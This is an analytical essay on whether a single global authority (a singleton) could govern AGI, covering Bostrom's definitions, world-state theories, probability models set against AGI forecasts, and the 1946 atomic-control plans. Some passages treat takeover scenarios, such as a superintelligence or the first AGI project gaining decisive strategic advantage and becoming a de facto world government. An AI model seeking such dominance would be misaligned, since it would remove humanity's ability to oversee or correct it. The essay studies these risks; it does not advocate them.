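# Singleton or multipolar world: whether one global authority is a realistic way to govern AGI

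## What a singleton is, and what a multipolar world is

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In a multipolar world, several independent powers persist, whether states, companies or AI systems, and none can dominate the rest. No singleton has ever existed on Earth. People argued about world government long before there were computers, but artificial intelligence has added the question of whether rival states and companies can safely handle machines more capable than people. Some writers doubt that they can, while others doubt that anyone should hold the power a single authority would need to do so.

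Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human cognitive work at least as well as people, but definitions vary. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), an essay on the AI market, applies the term to any system that can reliably plan and carry out complex tasks across domains. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, reserve it for systems that also seek power strategically. A forecast of AGI therefore means little unless it defines the term. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI.

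### One agency, two powers

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Under his definition, the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition does not specify how the agency came to power, what it consists of, or whether anyone would want to live under it.

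Whether an authority counts as a singleton also depends on its "domain". Bostrom allows for many singletons in the universe, provided they are too far apart to affect one another. In his view, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were within its reach.

His clearest examples are a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. Each qualifies only if no province, army or movement can break away from it or overthrow it. A superintelligent machine qualifies if no other entity can threaten it or thwart its plans. He suggests that such a machine might go almost unnoticed in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security.

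Bostrom's other examples stretch the idea. One is a moral code whose followers must treat one another better than they treat outsiders. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, so the code may spread to everyone. He counts the result as a singleton if the code prescribes enough to make world society act towards common goals. He would also count a world in which all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, because those values and the people who hold them would together form an "agency" in his broad sense.

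Neither the code nor the convergence clearly has the two powers. A moral code has no treasury, and agreement on values today gives nobody the means to stop someone who dissents later. These cases count as singletons only if the followers would punish or win over any defector, doing the work of a government without having one. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, written by Pablo, sets a looser requirement, that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. Bostrom also loosened his definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the defining feature is an agency "that can solve all major global coordination problems" (quoted in Zweibelson's *The Singleton Paradox*, 2023). A coordination problem is a situation, such as an arms race, in which everyone would gain from acting together but each party still has reason to act alone.

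A world government is thus one of several possible kinds of singleton, but not every world government would be one. For example, a world parliament whose members kept their own nuclear weapons would have formal authority over every member state but could not enforce it against the strongest.

The United Nations falls much further short. Article 2(7) of its Charter gives it no authority to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement under Chapter VII, under which the Security Council acts against threats to peace. Secretary-General António Guterres had a legal point when he told reporters in January 2026 that only the Security Council can oblige all member states to comply with its decisions on peace and security, as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse*. But the United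 States, Russia and China each hold a veto in the Council, and tensions between Washington and the other two had by then paralysed it, according to Prothom Alo's *Guterres warns UN could run out of cash by July*.

The UN's finances show more plainly that it has neither of Bostrom's powers, since one member can bring it close to bankruptcy. The UN cannot tax. It assesses dues, and a member two years in arrears loses its vote in the General Assembly. The United States, whose share of the regular budget is 22%, paid nothing in 2025, according to an unnamed official in The Independent's *United Nations faces 'imminent financial collapse' without urgent action, UN chief says*, and the organisation closed the year with a record $1.568 billion outstanding. It may not borrow from banks, so it slows its spending until money comes in (Massoud, 2026, *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*).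 At the start of July 2026 the UN's finance chief said that the cash would not last beyond August; 119 of the 193 members had paid by then, according to The Hitavada's *'UN risks going broke by Aug end'* (2026). The United States had also ordered its own withdrawal from 66 international bodies, nearly half of them at the UN.

### Between one authority and many

Several arrangements lie between a single authority and many equal powers, and a dominant coalition is the hardest to classify. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* lists a stable alliance of leading powers among the forms a singleton could take. A coalition can therefore count as a singleton if its members will stay united and no outsider can challenge them. If any member can leave and take its army with it, the world remains multipolar, however strong the alliance looks.

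A multipolar world can have a few rival states, each able to hurt the others badly, or a great many actors. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), a speculative essay on life after AGI, draws the same distinction among AI systems. It describes a range from an "AI-oligopoly", a small number of AIs in a semi-stable balance, to a "fully diluted" world of almost innumerable AIs. Game theory, which works out what each player should do given the others' options, suits a handful of players, while economics and evolutionary theory are better for analyzing a vast population.

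Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future unipolar if one superintelligence shapes it and multipolar if several do. Bostrom calls a world a singleton if it has a single agency at the highest level. A world with a thousand superintelligent systems that all answered to one unassailable government would therefore be multipolar by the first definition and a singleton by Bostrom's.

*Paths to singleton*, an outline of how an AI takeoff might end, uses the word more narrowly, only for a superintelligent agent that controls everything. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* uses it more loosely, which is more confusing, for a single company that captures the supply of AGI. The essay calls belief in such a singleton a fallacy because open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) have kept the market competitive. That may be right about the market, but it doesn't settle whether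 the world will have a single authority. A monopolist that a government can tax, regulate or break up is not a singleton, and a single world authority could preside over a competitive AI industry.

A society under a single authority can also be diverse. A liberal democratic state contains millions of people, firms and associations with their own goals, and Bostrom sees no reason why a singleton should contain fewer. It could deliberately encourage diversity, and it would not have to forbid experiments, since it could still intervene if one became dangerous. This ability to intervene is essential to a singleton, even if it rarely uses it.

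*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers a superintelligent system with one defined role in a layered structure of government. A constitution limits its mandate, while democratic lower tiers keep nearly all other functions and periodically renew the arrangement. The specification expressly excludes world government, but whether it also excludes a singleton depends on whether the lower tiers could really withdraw the mandate from a system far more capable than they are. They would remain supreme only if they could. Otherwise the world would have a singleton, whatever the constitution said and even if the system kept to its mandate.

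### What a singleton could fix, and what it could ruin

Bostrom argues for creating a singleton, provided it is a good one, because four coordination problems may be unsolvable while many independent agencies share the top level of decision-making.

Arms races are the most familiar problem. They are expensive even when no war follows, and with powerful enough weapons they could end in extinction. A similar race might break out over space: in a model by the economist Robin Hanson, competing colonists burn up the resources of the cosmos. Extreme inequality is Bostrom's third concern. A state, an elite or one individual might obtain a decisive technology, such as superintelligence, and use it to harm or dispossess everybody else. He concedes that the winner might then become a singleton, but argues that a singleton founded before anybody held the advantage could have distributed the benefits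 more fairly. The last problem is evolutionary. Competition may favour traits that nobody values. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for example through taxes and subsidies, whereas a state that tried this alone would fall behind less scrupulous rivals.

Any singleton, cruel or kind, ends arms races and races for territory between top-level powers, because it has no rivals. But a fair distribution, or an evolutionary path that people would endorse, depends entirely on the singleton's goals. Half of the case for a singleton therefore assumes that its founders get those goals right.

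The greatest disadvantage on Bostrom's list is that a singleton might go bad. States can go bad too, but when a singleton does, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and nothing outside can correct the failure.

A singleton would also end the competition between states that quietly corrects many of their failures. A country with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its neighbours. Other states may intervene or invade, some of its people may leave, inventions made elsewhere filter in, and more successful societies give reformers a model. None of this happens under a bad singleton. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself as a safeguard. That could slow its decline, but a singleton that began badly would have little reason to do the same.

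A lesser drawback is that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy. Whether the resulting waste would exceed the gains from coordination depends on their structure and technology. Bostrom cautions against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and meddlesome as large human bureaucracies can be. The last drawback is that trying to create a singleton could itself be a catastrophe if one nation or group tried to impose it by force on opponents with significant power of their own. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton could, in some situations, also have drawbacks and risks.

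### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom gave the name "singleton hypothesis" to the claim that intelligent life that began on Earth will eventually come under a singleton. He calls it an open question and thinks the hypothesis is more likely true than not, but he gives no probability.

His first reason is that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently to regional alliances and international institutions. If this trend continues, it ends in a singleton. The trend is real, but every earlier step left several units at the top, so the step from several to one has no precedent.

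Bostrom's second reason is technology, though he admits that it could also work against a singleton. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, faster communication and AI might all help one to form, but cryptography might hinder the kind that depends on strong central control. His third reason is that support for a singleton may grow if problems that only a singleton can solve become more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which he regards as the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, both came out of world wars.

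The route that matters most for AI is a technological breakthrough that gives one agency a decisive lead, which it then uses to prevent others from catching up. Such a lead is called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, another Effective Altruism Forum entry, adds that the advantage is always relative to the opposition, and that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to destroy. Later definitions are stricter. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), the holder must have effective countermeasures to every possible move by its opponents. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries about its AI programme, the holder must also be able to keep its position indefinitely.

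Even in hindsight, it is hard to judge whether the American atomic monopoly of 1945 gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book led by KatjaGrace (2014), one reader thought that the United States could have dominated the world had it attacked Soviet cities at once and kept up its supply of bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and was unlikely to collapse after losing a few more cities. Grace observed that even if the country had such an advantage, a small group inside it would have struggled to use it to take over the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI, between new weapons that bring sweeping advantages but leave a rival's nuclear deterrent intact and a "strategic monopoly" that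 would leave rivals at one state's mercy. Only the monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage.

Bostrom's final consideration is that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable, if its security technology can stop internal challengers from emerging. This gives the word "eventually" a great deal of force. He offers no calculation, but a simple one makes the point. Suppose that a singleton never ends once it exists, and that in each century without one the chance of its forming is 1%. The probability that one has formed after *n* centuries is then

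1 − 0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 10% after ten centuries, 50% after sixty-nine and 63% after a hundred. Any constant chance above zero leads to near-certainty in the end, unless civilisation perishes first. Yet under the same assumption the chance of a singleton within the next twenty years is about 0.2%. The figures are only an illustration, and the chance need not be constant, since the arrival of AGI might raise it sharply in a particular decade. But one can consistently accept the hypothesis and expect no singleton in any period that a government plans for. The state of the UN's finances is weak evidence about the distant future for the same reason, and *The Future of Human Evolution* warns against judging the long run by passing trends in international affairs.

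### Tyranny weighed against extinction

In *Singleton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in the same Oxford circle as Bostrom, considers whether to push for a world government. He thinks one would reduce most existential risks, meaning dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently and drastically cut down its potential. The danger of nuclear war would fade, there would be a common strategy against pandemics, and workable rules for synthetic biology or AI would become at least conceivable. But a world government would also make a stable tyranny with mass surveillance more likely, which would itself be an existential risk. Deciding whether to push for one therefore means comparing the reduction in the other risks with the added chance of tyranny.

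To make the comparison manageable, he sets a modest standard, which a world government meets if it is no worse than any of today's developed democracies. People who disagree about the ideal society can mostly agree that a democratic world government would be better than a despotic one. The standard also keeps the inquiry focused on whether to have a world government at all. Showing that a fully transparent world government is better than a secretive one helps with that decision only if the transparent one would be worth its risks and the secretive one would not.

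Armstrong concludes from a first look at history, which he calls informal, that dictatorships are not very stable, that regimes are especially likely to get worse just after a dramatic or violent transition, and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. He cautions that this offers limited reassurance, because these regimes had neighbours and a singleton would not. Britain reformed in the nineteenth century with revolutionary France in view, and the governments of the Eastern bloc fell amid a mass exodus of their people. Isolated societies such as Tokugawa Japan would be a closer match, but there is no large, isolated and recent democracy to study. He ends with a research plan and gives no estimate. Of his three observations, the one about violent transitions is the most clearly relevant to policy, because a singleton created by conquest or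 emergency would start out in the period when regimes tend to deteriorate.

A reader of the post made the more basic objection that unification removes only the conflicts between states, and that these would probably turn into conflicts between interest groups inside one state. Secession, revolution, terrorism and ethnic or religious violence all occur within countries now, and national governments mismanage even predictable disasters. The reader asked why a larger government over a more diverse population should do better.

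One reply was that warring parties are generally less dangerous than warring nations. Another compared forestry, which many countries manage well within their borders, with fishing on the high seas, where the lack of a common authority has led to devastation. A fair objection was that a government can assign a forest plot by plot and hold one company responsible for each, but fish move, so even a single government would find fishing quotas hard to enforce.

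The objection is strong against world government. It applies differently to a singleton, because a government facing a serious civil war is not a singleton by Bostrom's definition. But this reply makes a singleton effective only by definition. The difficulty is then whether anyone could build an agency that meets the definition, starting from a divided world of armed states.

### Three questions to keep apart

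Bostrom's hypothesis concerns whether a singleton will ever form, and it sets no deadline. Whether a singleton would be better than the alternatives is another question. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat likelihood and safety separately. They tentatively judge that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one, because people are less likely to lose all power among several. They accept that long wars between the machines could overturn this judgement. Their models of likelihood do not depend on it, but they tell readers who favour a single superintelligence to reverse the recommendations they make.

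The remaining question is whether a singleton could form in time to govern AGI. It might form before AGI, through treaties and institutions, or together with AGI, if the first developer's lead grew into dominance. Neither is certain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) begins its list of what might follow the first AGI with "Not much", a case in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope without much difficulty. A singleton that formed a century after AGI would confirm Bostrom's hypothesis but come too late to govern how people built and first used AGI.

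## Whether a world government could form before AGI

World government is the most familiar form a singleton could take. Its weakness as a way to govern AGI is that it is unlikely to form before AGI is built. The argument for this has four steps.

1. A world government could govern the arrival of AGI only if it existed first.
2. The forces that might create one, such as trade, common institutions and the fear of war, work over generations.
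3. Forecasters expect AGI much sooner than that.
4. So a plan for AGI that needs a world government first will probably fail.

The argument has no standard source and is an inference from two separate literatures, one on world government and one on AI forecasts, though a few writers come close to it. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, ask whether global governance might come too late, but they are concerned with human extinction over the coming centuries and do not compare their dates with AGI forecasts. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, criticises "a priori international governance", his term for institutions, treaties or conditional commitments that governments create in advance. These are much more modest than a world government.

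The four steps suggest that a world government will probably come later than AGI, if it comes at all. They give no reason to think a world government less probable at any given date. If AGI turned out to help create one, an early AGI would even make a world government by 2100 more likely. The steps also imply that nobody should use world government as a precondition, and this is the safest of the conclusions because a precondition has to be dependable. A one-in-ten chance of uniting the world before AGI might justify some work towards union, but it would not justify leaving everything else until then.

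### Why some scholars expect a world state

The sense of a deadline for changing the political order is older than AI. The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, uses "nuclear one-worldism" to mean the view that nuclear weapons have changed the human situation so much that survival requires a different political order. He says this view dominated debate about the bomb from about 1945 to 1960. Many people expected a nuclear war unless the order changed, and thought very little time remained. Jebari and Adler recount James Burnham's 1947 argument that the bomb would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with sole control of nuclear weapons.

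The reasoning goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who held that people submit to a common power because even the weak can kill the strong. He did not apply this to states, which are much harder to destroy than people are to kill. Nuclear missiles narrow that difference. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt, 2003) borrows Deudney's comparison of states to billiard balls in the past and eggs now. If states are as fragile as individuals, they have the same reason to accept an authority above them.

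Nearly eighty years later, neither of Burnham's outcomes has happened, which gives reason to doubt the claim that AGI leaves a choice only between world government and ruin. It also supports the second step of the timing argument, since even nuclear weapons, which many people expected to be used within years, did not bring about a world government. Deudney would find the absence of a nuclear war less reassuring. He points out that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came closer to one than people had previously thought, and he attributes much of the outcome to luck.

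Some one-worlders never wanted a world state, because they feared it would decay into a despotism nobody could check. Deudney has developed an alternative, which Jebari and Adler describe as a global federal institution of mutual restraint. States would demobilise their most destructive weapons, keep the components apart and slow the steps towards using them. Several separate authorities would have to agree before any weapon was used. Every state, including the strongest, would depend on the arrangement for its security, but no central body would hold all the force.

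Governments have built parts of this. They agreed to restrict nuclear tests and to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, Antarctica and the seabed, and Washington and Moscow negotiated large cuts in their arsenals. Deudney says these achievements began to unravel around the turn of the century. He blames states for failing to maintain the agreements rather than the idea of arms control. That may be fair, but supporters of a world state want to replace arrangements that last only while their strongest members maintain them.

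Craig compares Deudney's plan with a "Weberian" world state, one that holds a monopoly on legitimate force, as Max Weber thought any state must. In Craig's view, illiberal nuclear powers would reject Deudney's plan today because it would amount to American supremacy, the same objection they had during the Cold War. He thinks only an authoritative world government could assure every state that the nuclear danger was permanently over. But these powers would also reject a world government that one of them effectively dominated. Craig's argument that a world state is needed therefore also gives a good reason to expect that it would take a long time to form.

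Wendt thinks the world state will come anyway. He too uses Weber's definition, and he lists three changes the present system would need. States would have to stop routinely seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and give an authority above them the right to make binding decisions about the use of force. The result could be looser than "world state" suggests. National armies could survive and carry out enforcement on its behalf, economic policy and culture could stay local, and no single leader would need to have final authority.

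Half of Wendt's mechanism is military. Without a common authority, a state that fears its neighbours arms itself, the neighbours respond, and a technological lead may decide the next war. This competition makes weapons steadily more destructive, so a government has to operate on a larger scale to protect its people. He doesn't think this is enough on its own to produce a world state, because states that can destroy one another also deter one another, and so can live with the danger as Hobbes's individuals could not.

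The other half is what he calls the struggle for recognition. People and groups want others to accept them as equals, and they sometimes risk their safety to get this. Unequal recognition tends to break down because those it slights resist, and those it favours get little satisfaction from the respect of people they consider inferior. Once states accept one another as equals, they fight for more limited aims, and eventually they join forces against the occasional aggressor. But a great power can still abandon this arrangement and go to war. Wendt therefore regards every stage short of a world state as unstable, because recognition is secure only when someone can enforce it against the strongest states.

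Even if Wendt's argument is right, it does not establish how soon a world state would form. He allows that events may block progress toward one for long periods. He guesses that it will emerge within "100–200(?) years", and says his argument does not depend on the guess. In another version of the article, *Why a World State is Inevitable*, his estimate was within 100 years. Wendt (2015) was still defending the inevitability of a world state more than a decade later, in a talk at Hiram College.

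Other scholars have disputed Wendt's claim that a world state is "inevitable". Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, replied that very little except death lies beyond the power of human free will. This objection is awkward for Wendt because he is known for the view that the lack of a world authority is "what states make of it". The chapter *Emergence of World Statehood* is more favourable. It considers his account an improvement on the debates of the 1940s because he explains how a world community could form over time, but finds it unclear what kind of claim he is making. Wendt concedes that nobody inside history can observe its end state. He offers the theory as a scientific conjecture, which evidence from past consolidation, the histories of existing states and computer simulations could make more or less credible.

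Jebari and Adler expect a "world system of governance" within one or two centuries, by which they mean global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that people see as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, as would Deudney's system of restraint or a union of democracies so closely bound by trade and common institutions that war between them had become practically impossible. Since they accept any of these, their forecast is easier to satisfy than Wendt's, and it could come true without a world government ever forming.

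Their evidence about how fast the system could form is also thin, as they partly admit. They cite the growth of international bodies and agreements over the past fifty years, including the International Criminal Court, and the rise in world trade from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. If such trends continue, and if liberal theorists are right about the effects of trade and institutions, they think the system should take a few centuries to form rather than millennia. But a country can trade heavily without accepting any authority above its own government.

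Jebari and Adler also discuss an objection from John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, who holds that institutions reflect the interests of powerful states and cannot restrain them, and that oceans prevent any one state from ruling the globe. They answer the point about oceans by listing technologies that project force over long distances, such as nuclear-powered fleets and long-endurance drones. These technologies help a would-be conqueror more than they help a peaceful union. They leave the point about institutions for others to answer, though it matters more for their own preferred examples.

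### Consolidation, and the states that came after 1945

Wendt's first piece of historical evidence is the fall in the number of independent political communities, from 600,000 in 1000 BC, by Robert Carneiro's estimate, to about 200 states today. Bostrom also draws on this long trend towards larger units. The trend does not support a date within the next two centuries. The number halved about every 260 years on average, and at that pace it would take roughly another two thousand years to fall from 200 to one. This extrapolation is crude, since consolidation surely did not proceed evenly. Still, Wendt's guess requires consolidation to run ten to twenty times faster than its average so far, so the guess must rest on his theory of modern weapons and recognition rather than on the trend.

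The number of states has risen since 1945, which counts against his argument. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193. Membership is an imperfect measure, because the founders left out some states that already existed, but much of the increase came from decolonisation, as Wendt acknowledges. A post on a world-order blog, CWPS (2025), treats the growth in the number of national states after 1945 as part of nationalism's return after the revulsion caused by the war. One might answer that colonial empires united people poorly and that the new states have more to do with one another than the old empires did. Even so, a voluntary world government would now need the consent of nearly four times as many members as the United Nations had at its founding.

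Similarly, three of the most destructive periods in modern history led to attempts at collective security but not to a world government. Wendt rightly cites these attempts, made after 1815, 1918 and 1945, as signs that destructive wars push states towards common arrangements, but the victors kept their own armies each time. The League of Nations had no force of its own and did not prevent the Second World War, and the United Nations remains far short of a government.

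Europe offers the best evidence that states can integrate more deeply. The founders of the European Coal and Steel Community pooled coal and steel, which armies depended on, so that France and Germany could not fight each other again. The European Union grew from it. Wendt considers the Union "not far" from meeting his requirements for a regional state, and says a completed version covering the globe would be a world state.

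The European Union, however, lacks the common monopoly on force that a world government would need. Seventy-five years after the coal and steel treaty, its members still command their own armed forces, and France has its own nuclear weapons. Britain left in 2020, and nobody tried to stop it by force. Integration was also easier for the Union's founding members, which were neighbouring democracies with American military protection and a common adversary. A world union would have no outside protector and, so far as anyone knows, no outside enemy. If integration has not given Europe a common monopoly on force in three generations, even under favourable conditions, the same process is unlikely to produce a global one in the next two or three decades.

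### Union or conquest

Governments could form a world government by agreement, or one power could impose it. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, treats these as ideal types and expects any real case to mix them. The distinction helps in judging whether a world government could form before AGI, because agreement and conquest are slow for different reasons.

Forming a world government by agreement would require national elites to give up power to global bodies, either gradually or all at once. Assadi mentions Robin Hanson's suggestion that national elites are merging into a single global elite whose habits of agreement might grow into a kind of government. Very different countries have similar rules on human cloning, which may be a sign of this. But existing global bodies generally have no coercive power. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian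 nuclear power, can do little more than withhold that help from a country it believes is seeking a bomb. In Assadi's view, global bodies would become a world government once they could directly enforce their decisions. That is a fair test, and existing bodies are far from meeting it.

He also finds it much easier to imagine nearly every country joining than every country. A few holdouts would not matter for many purposes, but for AGI they could matter more than all the members combined, because the state most likely to build it first has the least reason to put its programme under another authority. A union of 190 countries without the United States or China could not govern AGI.

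Assadi allows that a new faith or ideology might unite the world from a source nobody is watching. Somebody in AD 600 wondering which state would come to rule the Middle East and North Africa would naturally have compared Persia with Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam. The example is a good reason to be wary of extrapolating from the troubles of the United Nations. Although the early caliphate expanded within a few generations, it did so largely by conquest, over one region and against powers that had no nuclear weapons.

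A country would need an extraordinary advantage to conquer the whole world. Assadi considers one possible source, a sudden acceleration of growth in one country. His most dramatic version depends on AGI that improves itself until its owner is far ahead, so it cannot produce a world government before AGI. A milder acceleration might produce one earlier. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi imagines a similar leap taking some country from 15% to 95%. But Britain's rise took generations, and AI is the most obvious possible cause of a faster one.

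A country could also gain its advantage because its rivals stopped growing. If a country with 15% of world output grew by 3% a year while the rest of the world did not grow, it would take about 158 years to reach 95% of world output. A coalition that started with half of world output would need about a century. Even under these generous assumptions, both periods are far longer than most forecasts of the time until AGI.

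Military technology could shorten the period of unequal growth needed before one country could conquer the world. If one nuclear power learned to block missiles and the others did not, it might be able to conquer the world without a large economic lead. Weapons can also offset economic weakness. North Korea's give it far more influence than its economy would suggest, which is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's. In Assadi's account, a breakthrough in missile defence is the only route to world conquest that clearly requires neither AGI nor a long period of unequal growth. The defence would have to work against every rival's whole arsenal, and rivals who saw it coming would have strong reasons to prevent it.

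### The odds of a world state coming first

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions.

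As of July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a median date of October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system must pass a set of tests that includes a long conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, and the assembly of a model car from instructions. The 2050 forecast used a different definition, which may explain some of the gap. The institute has also said, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

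A simple model turns such dates into odds. Suppose that a world state and AGI each have a constant chance of arriving in any year, that neither affects the other, and that their median waiting times are *W* years and *A* years. The yearly rate for each is then ln 2 divided by its median, and the probability that the world state comes first is its share of the combined rate:

(ln 2 / *W*) ÷ (ln 2 / *W* + ln 2 / *A*) = *A* / (*W* + *A*)

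If the expected wait is 200 years for a world state, the upper end of Wendt's guess, and 24 years for AGI, which is the wait until 2050, the chance that the world state comes first is 24/224, or about 11%. With six years for AGI, it is 6/206, or about 3%. The table adds the lower end of Wendt's guess and a row that drops the institute's assumption that AGI arrives by 2100. That row assumes an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, half of which falls before 2050, so the chance by 2050 is 40%. A constant rate that fits both figures has a median of about 33 years.

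| Median wait for AGI | World state: median 100 years | World state: median 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years (Metaculus) | 6% | 3% |
| 24 years (the institute's experts, if AGI comes by 2100) | 19% | 11% |
| 33 years (the same experts, without that condition) | 25% | 14% |

These figures are rough illustrations. Wendt's guess, which he never called a median, is the least certain number in the table, but the conclusion does not require it to be accurate. For a world state to have an even chance of coming first, its median arrival date would have to match AGI's, which is 2050 on the slower forecast and 2032 on the faster one. Nothing in Wendt or in Jebari and Adler suggests a date that early.

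Assuming a constant yearly chance also overstates the probability that a world state forms before AGI. It implies that one is as likely to appear next year as in the year 2200, although Wendt names three large changes that must happen first. Suppose instead that these changes happen one after another, each with the same constant yearly chance once the previous one is complete, and that the whole sequence still has a median of 200 years. The probability of finishing before AGI then falls from 11% to about 3% using the institute's median, and from 3% to about 0.1% using Metaculus's.

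The assumption of independence could be wrong in either direction. Rivalry over AI may make great powers less willing to merge, which would lower the odds. A shared fear of AI might raise them, and so would an agreement to slow AI development, since it would leave more time for a world government to form. The model also leaves out crises.

### Whether a crisis, or AI itself, could bring union sooner

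Bostrom noted that a catastrophe could hasten political union. Suppose each year has a 1% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of a world war, and one in ten of these leads to a world government. Adding this to the simple model with medians of 200 and 24 years raises the probability that a world government comes before AGI from 11% to about 13%. If every such catastrophe led to a world government, which is far more than the record of 1815, 1918 and 1945 suggests, the probability would still be only about 32%. A catastrophe might also delay AGI by destroying chip factories or laboratories, which would raise the probability further, but nobody could responsibly adopt a catastrophe as a plan.

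Even after a catastrophe, agreement depends on what the leading states want at the time. Leicht recalls that the victors of the First World War were still in a costly naval arms race in 1922, four years after the war ended. The war had long since given them reasons for restraint, but the race paused when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need of more ships. This led to the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited one kind of weapon.

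AI short of AGI might make integration easier. Assadi suggests that AI assistants could help leaders foresee the consequences of their choices and handle very complex negotiations. New cryptographic methods might let a state prove a military fact without revealing the secrets behind it. For example, the United States might show that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing how they would survive. Reliable lie detection, if someone develops it, could help leaders convince one another of their resolve.

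These tools would remove some causes of war, but they would not obviously lead to a world government. States that understand one another better may find that they can settle their disputes without an authority above them. Better information alone would also not stop a state from later breaking an agreement, which is the reason for having an enforcer. To give a world government an even chance of forming before AGI, the tools would need to raise the yearly chance of one forming about eightfold on the 2050 forecast and about thirty-threefold on the 2032 one. Governments would also have to trust the tools with national survival by then.

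The most serious reply accepts the dates but questions the first step, because AGI may itself create the singleton. In a December post, CWPS (2025) expected a shared global power to appear "when we get to AGI", which it thought most estimates placed five to ten years away. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that the first AGI project would grow into a de facto world government. If either is right, a world government might exist within a decade or two, and Wendt's estimate of centuries would be irrelevant.

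The table would stay the same, because it concerns only whether world government or AGI comes first. A government that grew out of an AGI project could not have decided who built the AGI, what safeguards they used or whether they should have started, because the people running the project, and whichever state had power over them, would already have made those decisions. The timing argument therefore rules out world government as a precondition for AGI, but not as a result of it.

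## One international authority over one dangerous technology

An authority over a single technology would need much less power than a world government, so states might accept it sooner. They would keep their armies, taxes and borders, and answer to the authority only on that technology. The United States proposed such a body for atomic energy in June 1946, ten months after it bombed Hiroshima, but states never created it. In November 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would put AI under comparable control.

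### The atomic plans of 1946

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea of an atomic authority to the years before the first nuclear test. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and begin negotiations. By the end of 1945 Stalin had agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the State Department needed a plan to present to it.

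A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency, produced a plan for international control of atomic energy in March 1946. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its consultants, who assumed that inspection alone could not work. A country can use the same uranium plant for electricity or for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions as well as its equipment. The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and refinery and have a monopoly on all activity with a military use. Countries could run their own power stations, but only under licence and with fuel from the Authority.

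The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no country would begin the resulting arms race with a large lead. The consultants hoped this would make joining less frightening. They relied too heavily on "denaturing", an ineffective treatment meant to make fuel useless in a bomb but still usable in a reactor. They also left open whether the Authority would destroy the existing American bombs or keep them.

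Enforcement in this version depended on openness and cooperation between Washington and Moscow rather than on immediate punishment, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains in its account of the report. Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the American plan, told the commission on 14 June 1946 that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under his version, violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Baruch's version also returned mining and refining to private companies. The Authority would own or manage only activities that could endanger world security, and would license or inspect the rest.

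The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end, after control was established, and could keep making them until then.

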